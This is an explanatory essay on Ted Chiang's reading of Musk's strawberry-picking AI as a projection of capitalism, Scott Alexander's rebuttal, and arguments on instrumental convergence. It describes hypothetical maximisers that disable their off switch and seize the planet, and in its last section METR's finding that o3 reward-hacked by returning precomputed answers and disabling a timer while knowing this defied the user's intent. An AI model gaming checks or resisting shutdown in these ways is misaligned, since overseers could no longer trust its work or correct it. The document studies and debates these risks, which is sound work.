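# Ted Chiang's Reading of the Strawberry-Picking AI as a Projection of Capitalism

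## Musk's strawberry example and Chiang's essay of December 2017

BuzzFeed News published Ted Chiang's essay on artificial intelligence and capitalism, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, in December 2017 as part of a year-end series about the forces that had shaped people's lives. The essay discusses many technologists' fear that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, might wipe out humanity. Chiang argues that the executives who voice this fear are unknowingly describing their own companies. He thinks they imagine a machine that grows without limit and answers to nobody because they run firms that try to do the same.

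Chiang, born in 1967, is an American science fiction writer. By 2017 he had published about fifteen stories in 25 years. These stories had won four Nebula and four Hugo awards, the main prizes of the genre, and one became the film *Arrival*. He has a degree in computer science and worked as a freelance technical writer, but he is not an AI researcher, and the essay contains very little technical argument. Chiang argues by comparison, beginning with the strawberry example.

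### The strawberry picker

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the example to the journalist Maureen Dowd for an article that Vanity Fair published in the spring of 2017. Musk was already giving money to address his worries about AI. When Fortune (2017) recommended Dowd's article that March, it noted that he had donated millions to OpenAI, which it described as an ethics and research institution.

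In Chiang's retelling, somebody gives an AI the seemingly harmless job of picking strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, and may eventually conclude that the way to maximise its harvest is to end civilisation and cover the planet in strawberry fields. Humanity would die out as a side effect, though neither the AI nor anyone else in the story wishes anyone harm.

This wording is Chiang's paraphrase, and it is the version people usually quote. An article about OpenAI from the technology publisher O'Reilly, for instance, describes Musk's example in two of Chiang's sentences, taken from Matt Levine's finance newsletter, without naming Chiang. Details such as the talk of maximising output therefore can't safely be attributed to Musk.

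The basic idea is certainly Musk's, though, because he had used it before. At a conference in October 2014 he told the writer Walter Isaacson about a program for deleting spam e-mail that improves itself until it finds that the best way to end spam is to remove the people who produce it. In *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, Geier (2014) quotes him on the general worry that a self-improving machine could have a utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) that is "something that's detrimental to humanity". The strawberry example is the purer of the two because the people in it merely live on the land, whereas the spam program targets them.

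Both stories descend from the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in its design, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose paperclips because he wanted a completely arbitrary goal.

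### How a maximiser gets to strawberry fields

Chiang remarks that the scenario sounds absurd to most people. The reasoning behind it is simple enough to put in a table. A maximiser is an agent that ranks plans only by how much of one quantity they yield. Suppose the strawberry picker is a maximiser choosing among three plans. The figures are imaginary.

| Plan | Strawberries a year | Deaths | Score if each death costs 1 million strawberries | Score if each death costs 10 million strawberries |
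|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the present fields | 20 million | 0 | 20 million | 20 million |
| Buy more farms | 2 billion | 0 | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Take all land and prevent shutdown | 40 quadrillion | 8 billion | 32 quadrillion | −40 quadrillion |

A maximiser compares the plans only by the column of strawberries, where the third plan wins by a factor of 20 million. The deaths have no effect on the ranking.

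A weak machine cannot carry out the third plan, so it will tend its fields, perhaps buy some farms, and appear to do its job well. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent that cares only about calculating decimals of pi and cooperates with people for as long as that yields more decimals. Once it expects to get more by destroying the human species, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal is the same, because its options have changed.

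A strawberry picker could have a reason to "prevent shutdown" even if it doesn't fear death or mind being off. If its owners have a one in ten chance of switching it off before the harvest, its plan to buy farms will yield 1.8 billion strawberries on average instead of 2 billion. Disabling the switch is then the better choice as long as doing so reduces the harvest by less than 200 million.

Asking for a fixed number of strawberries instead of as many as possible would not obviously help either. Bostrom considers an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check the count, and then to verify that check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent, even a tiny gain is a reason to continue.

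Adding a term for human harm does change the ranking, as the last two columns show. A penalty of ten million strawberries per death moves the third plan from first place to last, but a penalty of one million leaves it first. The break-even point is about five million, and a designer who sets the penalty lower than that still gets the strawberry planet. Even the higher penalty is only safe for a while, because the number of people is fixed and the supply of land may not be. With three Earths to plant, the harvest rises to 120 quadrillion strawberries against a penalty of 80 quadrillion, which puts the third plan back in first place.

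Thorstad (2026) names both failures in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent shows "catastrophic underweighting" if it gives too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, and "rapid swamping" if its other goals can grow large enough to outweigh that disempowerment. Thorstad doubts that anyone will build and deploy agents with failures this severe.

### Instrumental convergence

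The reasoning would be nearly the same if the AI's goal were to make paperclips or calculate decimals of pi, since land would still be useful and the off switch would still be an obstacle. This is called instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Bostrom lists five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the simple example that a dead agent can neither fetch the coffee nor make paperclips.

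Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Thorstad separates three claims that are often made together: that power helps with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. In the table's terms, he has a harm term with a large weight. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim, which is necessary for the catastrophe.

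Tarsney is more sympathetic. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, assigns it final goals at random without favouring any outcome in advance, and asks whether it would seek power more often than not. He finds some truth in the idea. But in many situations nobody can tell which option brings more power without knowing the agent's goals, so the idea has no predictive value there. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

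The strawberry picker is an agent of that sort, and in Musk's story it has no second value to hold it back, so the conclusion follows if one accepts the set-up. The set-up is doubtful, because a very capable machine might not have one overriding goal and might never be in a position to take everything. A critic could attack either assumption on technical grounds, but Chiang mostly asks why technologists find such a machine believable.

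### The essay as an argument

Chiang writes as an essayist and moves back and forth between machines and companies. Put in order, his main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is such a loose notion that one could picture it in almost any form with equal justification.
2. The technologists who fear it keep picturing one form, a machine that pursues growth with a single mind, ignores the consequences and escapes all outside control.
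3. Silicon Valley companies behave in this way, or would like to.
4. When people are free to imagine anything, and what they imagine matches their own habits, the habits explain the picture.
5. Therefore the superintelligence that Silicon Valley fears is unrestrained capitalism in disguise.

Chiang does not state the fourth premise explicitly, but his conclusion does not follow without it, because a resemblance between two things can have many causes.

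Chiang's argument depends on the first premise more than its place in the essay suggests. He offers two alternatives to the strawberry picker: a benevolent genie that solves all the world's problems, and a mathematician that spends its time on theorems too abstract for any human to follow. If these are just as reasonable, the preference for the strawberry picker must come from the people who chose it.

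Bostrom had defined a superintelligence in 2003 as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes chess computers. It also excludes corporations, which Bostrom considers too loosely integrated to count as intellects. But the definition covers only ability and leaves open what the machine is trying to achieve. Bostrom is closer to Chiang on this point than one might expect, because his orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which allows for both the genie and the mathematician.

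Chiang and Bostrom differ over the mathematician. Chiang treats it as harmless, and as proof that the idea could have developed differently. Bostrom's nearest equivalent, an agent calculating pi, also has reason to take over the planet, because it could turn matter into computers and people could interfere with it. Instrumental convergence is therefore an argument against "equal justification". If the argument is sound, we should expect machines with many different goals to expand, regardless of who imagines them. It may be unsound, or too weak to support that conclusion, as Thorstad argues. Chiang does not discuss instrumental convergence, which is the largest gap in his essay.

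For the third premise he has a run of cases:

- Facebook's motto used to be "Move fast and break things". The company later changed it to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", which Chiang takes to mean that Facebook wanted to protect what it had built itself and nothing that belonged to anyone else.
- Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Uber presented this as disruption of the loan business; Chiang calls it predatory lending.
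- Google, Facebook and Amazon dominate their markets but do not raise prices for consumers. They therefore fall outside the traditional test for a monopoly, and antitrust authorities leave them alone. Running a business online without Google's services is, he writes, almost impossible.

Chiang gives no figures, and his cases show different things. A motto is evidence of an attitude, the car loans are a practice that hurt identifiable people, and market power is an outcome that a company can reach by ruthlessness or by having the better product. None of the four companies pursued one quantity above everything else, and Chiang does not quite say that they did. His strawberry picker does what every startup *wishes* it could do, which is to grow exponentially until it has destroyed its competitors. The cases support this claim about ambition reasonably well. But it is a weaker premise than the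 essay's conclusion suggests, since a company that has to deal with courts, customers and staff is far from being a maximiser.

The parallel also covers freedom from outside control, which the imagined AI shares with the internet as people in technology see it. Chiang points out that they have treated the internet as beyond the reach of government since John Perry Barlow's manifesto of 1996. He says that anyone who objects that humans would never give a machine so much autonomy will be told that they have misunderstood the situation and that the idea of an off button does not apply. He recognises this attitude in Silicon Valley's followers of Ayn Rand, who ask who will stop them rather than who will let them.

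This is a fair description of the imagined machine, but the speech that opens the essay complicates it as a description of Musk. Chiang quotes Musk telling a meeting of American governors in July 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. In the transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk goes on to ask for regulation before anything goes wrong, and his reasoning is close to Chiang's own. He says companies have to race to build AI because a competitor that gets there first "will crush you", and shareholders will want to know why the firm is not moving faster. He argues that only a regulator can make all of them pause at once.

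The speech supports Chiang's link between AI risk and capitalism, since Musk himself locates the danger partly in competition between firms, though this also shows that he is aware of the link. It weakens Chiang's case in another way, because Musk asks the government to slow down his own industry and so can evidently conceive of outside control. Chiang has an answer of sorts in a parenthesis, where he says that such billionaires saw nothing wrong with ruthlessness while they were the ones practising it, and only worry that somebody else might be better at it. That may be true of Musk, but the essay offers no evidence for it beyond the comparison itself.

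Chiang also argues that the strawberry-picking AI and corporations both lack what he calls insight, the capacity to recognise one's own condition and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. He compared companies and AI again in The New Yorker in 2023.

### What the summaries leave out

Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) reduced Chiang's essay, within days of its publication, to the message that the catastrophe Musk foretells has already arrived in the form of predatory capitalism. The summary omits three of Chiang's points, which makes him sound more cynical and more radical than he is.

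Chiang thinks the fears are sincere. He rejects the tempting idea that the warnings are a deliberate ploy by companies such as Google and Facebook to draw attention away from their trade in users' data. If they were, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook should be issuing the loudest ones, and Zuckerberg is rather complacent about AI. One man's behaviour is thin evidence, but Chiang's argument needs people who really are afraid and who have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", because a fear faked for business reasons would only reveal a strategy.

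Chiang's remedy is also milder than the headlines. He asks companies "not to abandon capitalism completely, just to rethink the way they practice it". Salon quotes the two sentences before this one, in which he appeals for corporations to wake up, but leaves this one out. He means the kind of wake-up call a person gets from friends, family or a therapist, which might help a company see that a larger market share does not justify ignoring everything else.

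Chiang's appeal to companies for insight fits poorly with his own diagnosis. He argues that capitalism does not reward managers for insight and erodes their capacity for it by making them replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's. If so, appealing to their insight is unlikely to work, and regulation is the more natural remedy. Chiang does raise regulation. He finds it ironic that people discuss how to make an AI "friendly" when society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good, and he suspects that friendly AI is more fun to think about, much as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than dealing with global warming. But he proposes no particular rule, and the essay ends with the appeal to companies.

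The third omission is the most consequential. Besides calling corporations dangerous, Chiang says that the fears, though genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and that they reflect instead the inability of technologists "to conceive of moderation as a virtue". He gives only brief independent support for this. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that had become the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself, did not worry him, because its methods were of no use for physical tasks and a robot that could scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off. That was a judgement about the technology of 2017. The rest of his case against the threat depends on the psychology of the people who believe in it, and a reader can accept everything he says about Uber and Facebook and still ask whether a machine might do what Musk described. Scott Alexander asked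 that question a month later on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), where he described Chiang's method as "projection", a word Chiang himself had not used.

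## Scott Alexander's reply of January 2018 and the answers to it

Alexander, a psychiatrist who admires Chiang's fiction, begins his reply on Slate Star Codex by calling the likeness between corporations and superintelligent AIs "a good point". He explains that both are optimisation processes, which steer outcomes towards some measure. Evolution steers towards reproductive fitness, capitalism towards money and politics towards electability. Humans optimise too, but so untypically that Alexander groups the other optimisers separately and expects them to resemble one another. A company or an AI could, for instance, have full information about what people value and no incentive to act on it.

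This concession helps Chiang less than it seems to, because his argument needs the likeness to come from the minds of the people who imagine the machine. Alexander instead attributes it to the tendency of anything that pushes hard towards one narrow measure to neglect everything else. If he is right, a correct forecast of such a machine would sound like a description of a ruthless company, even if the forecaster had never come across one.

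### Four objections

Alexander first objects that a likeness between two things can't show that one of them will never exist. Fusion power plants resemble stars, but nobody infers that stars are the real fusion plants and that humanity will never build any. The logic is sound, and if anything the example supports the opposite conclusion, since stars prove that fusion works. But Chiang uses the likeness to explain why technologists believe in the danger, not to argue that the existence of corporations makes superintelligence impossible, so the objection doesn't address his argument.

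Alexander's second objection addresses the argument Chiang did make, which diagnoses a whole region of California with projection. Alexander says he is very reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient well. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say her husband hates their children, decide she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

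Alexander says people can find such resemblances anywhere, and he gives two examples. In one, superstar physicists like Einstein draw university money away from the arts, so they imagine stars that suck in everything around them and call them black holes. In the other, Enrico Fermi's discoveries about the atom led to Leo Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt, then to the bomb project, and then to the destruction of two cities, so physicists who were living through a chain reaction thought that particles behaved that way too. Black holes and chain reactions are both real, so a story about why an idea suits its believers can be irrelevant to whether the idea is true.

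The mock cases are a little unfair to Chiang, because physicists had equations and experiments, whereas nobody in 2017 could observe a superintelligence. Two of Alexander's readers made the same point without this problem. Wrong Species wrote that thousands of other things could replace capitalism in Chiang's argument. MostlyCredibleHulk suggested communism, since a totalitarian state can subordinate a whole society to one goal, however much people suffer. If the strawberry planet looks as much like a Soviet plan as like Uber, its resemblance to Uber is weak evidence that capitalists based it on their own habits.

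Alexander's third objection is historical. He says the worry began with Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who he thinks was then living in Chicago. He says leading AI scientists then publicized it, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before any Silicon Valley tycoon did. The part about Bostrom is easy to confirm, because his paperclip paper came out fourteen years before Musk's strawberry story.

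The idea of a machine or servant that gets out of hand is far older. The commenter Andrew Cady pointed out that *The Terminator* came out in 1984, when Bostrom was a child. Luke Perrin cited the sorcerer's apprentice in *Philopseudes*, a satire by Lucian, who lived long before there were venture capitalists. Nancy Lebovitz thought that tale was a lot like the paperclip maximiser, because the magic servant pursues a simple goal without limit.

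So the habits of Silicon Valley can't explain where the idea came from, but Chiang doesn't quite say that they do. He writes that doomsayers had been giving similar warnings for some time and that only their visibility was new, and he asks why so many technologists take the scenario seriously. An idea can begin with an Oxford philosopher and still become popular among executives for bad reasons. Given this history, Chiang's argument can only explain the idea's popularity, and it doesn't address the philosopher's own reasons.

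Finally, Alexander compares AI risk to global warming. Hollywood celebrities often warn about the climate, and people were then learning about harassment in Hollywood. No sensible writer would conclude that harassment is the real problem and that the celebrities are projecting their own failings onto carbon dioxide. Alexander challenges his readers to find any difference between that argument and Chiang's. He thinks the climate example only looks worse because we are already convinced that global warming is real.

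That is a bigger difference than he allows. We are convinced of climate change by temperature records and the physics of carbon dioxide, which anyone can assess without thinking about actors. Evidence of that kind makes the psychology of the loudest believers irrelevant. The two men's real disagreement is over whether AI risk had comparable support in January 2018, and neither examines that question in depth.

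### Whether Chiang was writing about AI at all

The post drew 362 comments, and several commenters told Alexander that he had missed the point. According to komponisto, the essay is about capitalism, and Chiang's message is that capitalism is dangerous for the sort of reasons that make billionaires fear AI. On this reading, the comparison would be an argument against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless. Another reader, danielsodash, found Chiang neutral about AI, or perhaps complacent, and proposed worrying about both AI and capitalism. ChuckleberryFinn called the post pointless and pedantic, arguing that Chiang only ranks AI below capitalism as it now operates and never says that the fear is absurd.

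The text doesn't support this defence of the essay. The commenter adder quoted Chiang's remark about the fears, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Taken alone, the remark is modest and correct, since a sincere fear can be mistaken. But Chiang attributes the fears to the technologists' own immoderation, which leaves no role for an actual danger. He also writes that "we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division", which is a judgement about AI.

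Chiang later said much the same thing in an interview. Perrigo's TIME profile quotes him as saying that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is a really interesting story idea, but that hearing people discuss it as something that will actually happen is "just jarring". Chiang does dismiss the danger, so Alexander was entitled to object, though ChuckleberryFinn is right that Chiang never sets out to prove AI safe.

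The commenter Mellow Irony argued that Chiang's dismissal of fears about AI also weakens his case against corporations. If a dangerous AI is like capitalism, people who fear one have a reason to fear the other. Chiang instead treats work on friendly AI as something people do because it is fun, and a defender of Facebook could dismiss people who worry about Facebook in the same tone.

A reader called Not A Random Name objected instead to Alexander's method. He said that Alexander three times restates Chiang's argument as something silly and then refutes the silly version. He admitted that this was only a rule of thumb for spotting straw men, but he distrusted the pattern because it can be used just as easily against correct views. Another commenter, carvenvisage, answered that Alexander was testing the structure of an argument, so a reader needs only Chiang's essay to judge the result. Judged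 against that essay, the complaint is fair about the fusion parallel but unfair about projection, since Chiang does say that Silicon Valley created its devil unconsciously.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts both men among his favourite writers, sided with Alexander within days. His *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018) summarises Chiang's argument as saying that superintelligent AI and capitalism both relentlessly optimise for something that doesn't quite fit human well-being, but that only capitalism is a real danger because only capitalism exists. Häggström rightly calls that last step a non sequitur. Superintelligent AI can't harm anyone before it exists, but the time to look for faults in it is before it is built.

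Chiang doesn't state that inference explicitly. He says he is "far more concerned" about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and one can defend that ranking without claiming that the risk from superintelligence is imaginary. The commenter vV_Vv did so by arguing that worrying about superintelligence while neglecting present-day capitalism is like worrying about asteroids while living in an unstable building in an earthquake zone. That argument is reasonable, but it needs estimates of how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much attention would help. Chiang gives none of these for AI beyond his remarks about Go and scrambled eggs.

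Sniffnoy, who agreed with Alexander, pointed out that Alexander's post contains no direct argument that an AI would behave as people fear. Alexander replied that he would answer a direct argument once Chiang made one, and he linked to his earlier introduction to the subject. Not A Random Name objected that refuting Chiang's reasoning doesn't show that Chiang is wrong, and that a reader who doesn't already trust Alexander gets little from the post.

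Sniffnoy then observed that Chiang *had* argued directly, by claiming that one could imagine superintelligence in almost any form with equal justification. The commenter petealexharris thought this claim defeats itself, because someone who has no idea what form the machine will take has no grounds for assuming that most forms are safe. Peter added that a harmless theorem-proving machine would not stop somebody else from building a harmful one.

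Some invented numbers make Peter's point stronger. Suppose that only one design in ten is dangerous and developers build twenty unrelated systems powerful enough to matter. The chance that all twenty are harmless is 0.9^20, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that at least one is dangerous. Real systems wouldn't be unrelated, because developers copy each other, and one in ten may be far too high. Still, complete uncertainty about what form superintelligence will take is a poor reason to be calm about it.

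### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for the kind of reasoning that Alexander calls projection. Such an argument tries to show that a belief is unsupported because of how people came to hold it. It must establish both that some process explains why people hold the belief and that this process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 39 degrees meets both conditions, so its reading is no evidence that a patient has a fever, though the patient may still have one.

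Suppose a reader gives the AI threat a 10% chance of being real before hearing from any executive. If executives would warn of the threat with 60% probability whether or not it is real, their warnings carry no information and the reader should stay at 10%. If they would warn with only 30% probability when the threat isn't real, their warnings would double the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and the reader should move up to about 18%. The projection argument can therefore cancel the weight of the executives' testimony, but it can't push the reader below 10% unless executives are more likely to warn of the threat when it is unreal, and Chiang gives no reason to think they are.

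Even if Chiang's argument succeeded completely, it would therefore not affect Bostrom's, and there are reasons to doubt that it succeeds. If a ruthless attitude to business produces the fear of AI, as Chiang's first premise holds, Mark Zuckerberg ought to have it, yet Chiang himself calls him complacent about AI. The commenter Brett similarly doubted that the premise fits Bill Gates, who was giving much of his fortune away, or Musk, who put his early wealth into rockets and electric cars when there were quicker ways to get richer. Brett's objection is not decisive, since Chiang accuses the two of stopping at nothing to reach their goals, whatever those goals are. But it does show how loosely Chiang has defined the trait that is supposed to cause the fear.

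The second premise is even harder to defend. Some believers were persuaded by the argument from instrumental convergence. They could be wrong, but they could also find a flaw in the argument and change their minds, so their belief depends to some degree on whether the argument is good. To apply the premise to the executives, Chiang would have to show that such reasons played no part in their belief, and he doesn't try.

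AI also differs from black holes in a way that weakens his case, because the people who build an AI influence what it pursues, whereas an astronomer's character has no effect on a black hole. The commenter yodelyak thought the most likely builders of a runaway AI were companies that put money first, and so regarded Chiang's worry about capitalism as part of the problem of AI risk. If so, executives who expect the machine to share their habits might be both projecting and right. Another reader, Evan Þ, asked why, if Gates and Musk really will stop at nothing, Chiang is convinced that a superintelligence won't be like that.

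Moreover, anyone can explain an opponent's belief this way. Alexander jokes that Chiang sees science fiction everywhere because he writes it. ChuckleberryFinn attributes Alexander's post to affection for his new hometown. A company that profits from AI has an obvious motive for thinking it safe. Each of these explanations has to pass the same two-part test before it counts against anyone's belief.

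### Who holds the fear now

If the fear came from Silicon Valley's business habits, one would expect it to be much more common there than elsewhere. Surveys can roughly test this.

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as coming soon, so most of the figures in circulation are from the October 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that round's answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that some people gave much higher numbers than the rest. Grace,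 Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the same survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

These numbers depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced a good deal by then. Grace and her co-authors checked whether particular groups were more likely to take part in the 2023 survey, so that survey is the better guide to what researchers think.

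Newer evidence from inside the field mostly concerns the speed of AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though people can want that for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, gives a clearer reason. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, warned of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that intense competitive pressure keeps each company from slowing down alone. The statement doesn't show what colleagues who didn't sign it think. But Chiang described people who had disguised capitalism as a machine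 without noticing, and these signatories discuss both the risk from AI and the competition between companies in one short statement.

Some critics of the fear share Chiang's priorities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that speculation about the far future distracts from today's problems with discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Specialists don't seem to divide neatly into those who worry about present harms and those who worry about future ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts. The centralisation of power, which is close to Chiang's concern, was picked by 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%, or about five fewer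 people.

Three polls from 2026 asked Americans related questions: one by YouGov, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February to March | 2,177 adult US citizens | Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
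| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

The first two rows don't show a trend, because YouGov asked whether any technology *will* end humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten it. YouGov's poll is the most useful for Chiang's thesis, because it separates out people who have ever worked in the technology industry. Of these, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents, a difference within the poll's margin of error of about three points. Few of them will have run a startup, so the comparison doesn't directly test Chiang's claim about executives, but it does show that people who have worked in the industry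 are not, as a group, unusually concerned.

The change over time also fits poorly with Chiang's reading, because the worry has grown among American liberals, who are not known for supporting unrestrained capitalism. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Many people also seem to share both Chiang's worry and Musk's. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

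These polls do not show why people fear AI, because someone who is projecting and someone who has studied Bostrom's argument can give the same answer. The public may also have picked up the fear from the executives Chiang was writing about, in which case its spread is not independent support for it. Opinions from 2026 also cannot show what motivated Musk in 2017, when AI was far weaker. A proper test of projection, which these polls do not provide, would compare people who know equally much about AI but differ in how ruthlessly they do business, ideally before they had heard the warnings.

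## Whether a capable machine would improve itself and reconsider its goal

Chiang also makes claims about machines, and their truth doesn't depend on what anyone fears. The main one in his 2017 essay concerns insight, a word psychologists use for a patient's awareness of being ill. Chiang extends it to the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour, which he thinks most humans have and animals lack. He believes such insight would be the best test of whether an AI is thinking at a human level. The strawberry picker fails this test. It solves problems that no person could, but it never steps back to ask whether its present course is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. He writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own.

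### Good by what standard?

If the picker does step back to judge its plan, it will judge by the only standard a maximiser has, the number of strawberries, and find the plan excellent. It could consider a more moderate goal, but it would judge that option by its current goal, and an AI with moderate goals grows far fewer strawberries. It would therefore keep its current goal, and even if it could describe its own condition perfectly, it would see nothing wrong with it. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an index of ideas from the field, uses the term "reflective stability" for this property, in which an agent prefers to keep its way of thinking and builds successors that think the same way.

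Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill helps an agent work out how to get more land, but doesn't give it a reason to stop wanting land. If Bostrom is right, Chiang had no reason to expect that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also be wise enough to leave it alone. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely in the machines people actually build, so a reader can accept it and still think that a company is very unlikely to end up with a strawberry maximiser.

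Alexander makes a similar point by separating knowing what people value from caring about it. On Slate Star Codex he says that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, since it consists of humans who know that, but it has no incentive to use the knowledge. For AI, he refers readers to section 4.1 of his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), where an AI has the goal of curing cancer as quickly and surely as possible. It breaks into a nuclear base's computers and fires its missiles to wipe out humanity, which brings the number of cancer cases to zero. The AI can work out that people will hate this, but its command did not include what people like. Alexander compares this to contraception. We know evolution gave us sexual desire because desire led to children, but we use condoms anyway because we have no particular loyalty to evolution's "plan".

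Contraception is a good example because it shows a real intelligent creature understanding what its design was for and not caring. But Chiang could use the same example to support his own view. A couple who use a condom have noticed an urge, understood where it comes from and decided how far to follow it, which is very close to what he means by insight. Evolution selected for one thing and produced an animal with many conflicting values. In 2017 humans were the only general intelligence anyone had seen, so Chiang could fairly say that the single-minded genius is the unusual case and that anyone predicting one needs evidence. This answer works against the strawberry picker, but less well against a machine that has many values and doesn't value human welfare.

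Stinson offers Chiang another answer in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter for a book on his philosophy. She argues that a superintelligence must by definition be able to choose its goals and consider questions about values. She suspects that the paperclip story mixes up the fear that a machine will pick bad goals for itself with the fear that it will carry out silly orders without hesitation. She seems partly right, since popular versions of the story do shift between the two. But a machine that could out-plan and out-argue humanity without being able to question its goal would be just as dangerous, even if it didn't deserve the name "superintelligence".

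Stinson also asks how an AI could understand people well enough to defeat every attempt to stop it and still not understand that nobody wants more paperclips. Alexander would say that it understands this and keeps making them anyway. In 2017 nobody could check, because no AI understood what its users meant. The FAQ assumes that computers follow instructions without trying to interpret them. That assumption is obsolete now that language models interpret what they are told, so researchers can look for a machine that understands what its users intend and ignores it.

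### Models that know better

Researchers have found some evidence about AI insight in cases of reward hacking, where an AI scores well on its measure without doing the intended task. Early examples provide little such evidence. A program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a race.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a different case, in which METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, instead of computing it. It also disabled a function so that the scorer could not measure the true running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks,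 o3 consistently thought that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR also tried asking for honesty in advance. It added various instructions to one task, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
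|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 |
| The result will help researchers fight Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance. The people who had tried METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

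These results favour Alexander, because the model could say what the user wanted and mostly did something else. The evidence is weaker than it looks in one respect, since o3 gave its verdict when asked afterwards and may never have considered the question while working. Chiang could call that a clear lack of insight, as he says people often need a friend or a therapist to point out what they are doing. But the instructions in the table were reminders of this kind, and they barely helped. METR adds that o3 might have treated the tasks as a game and might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

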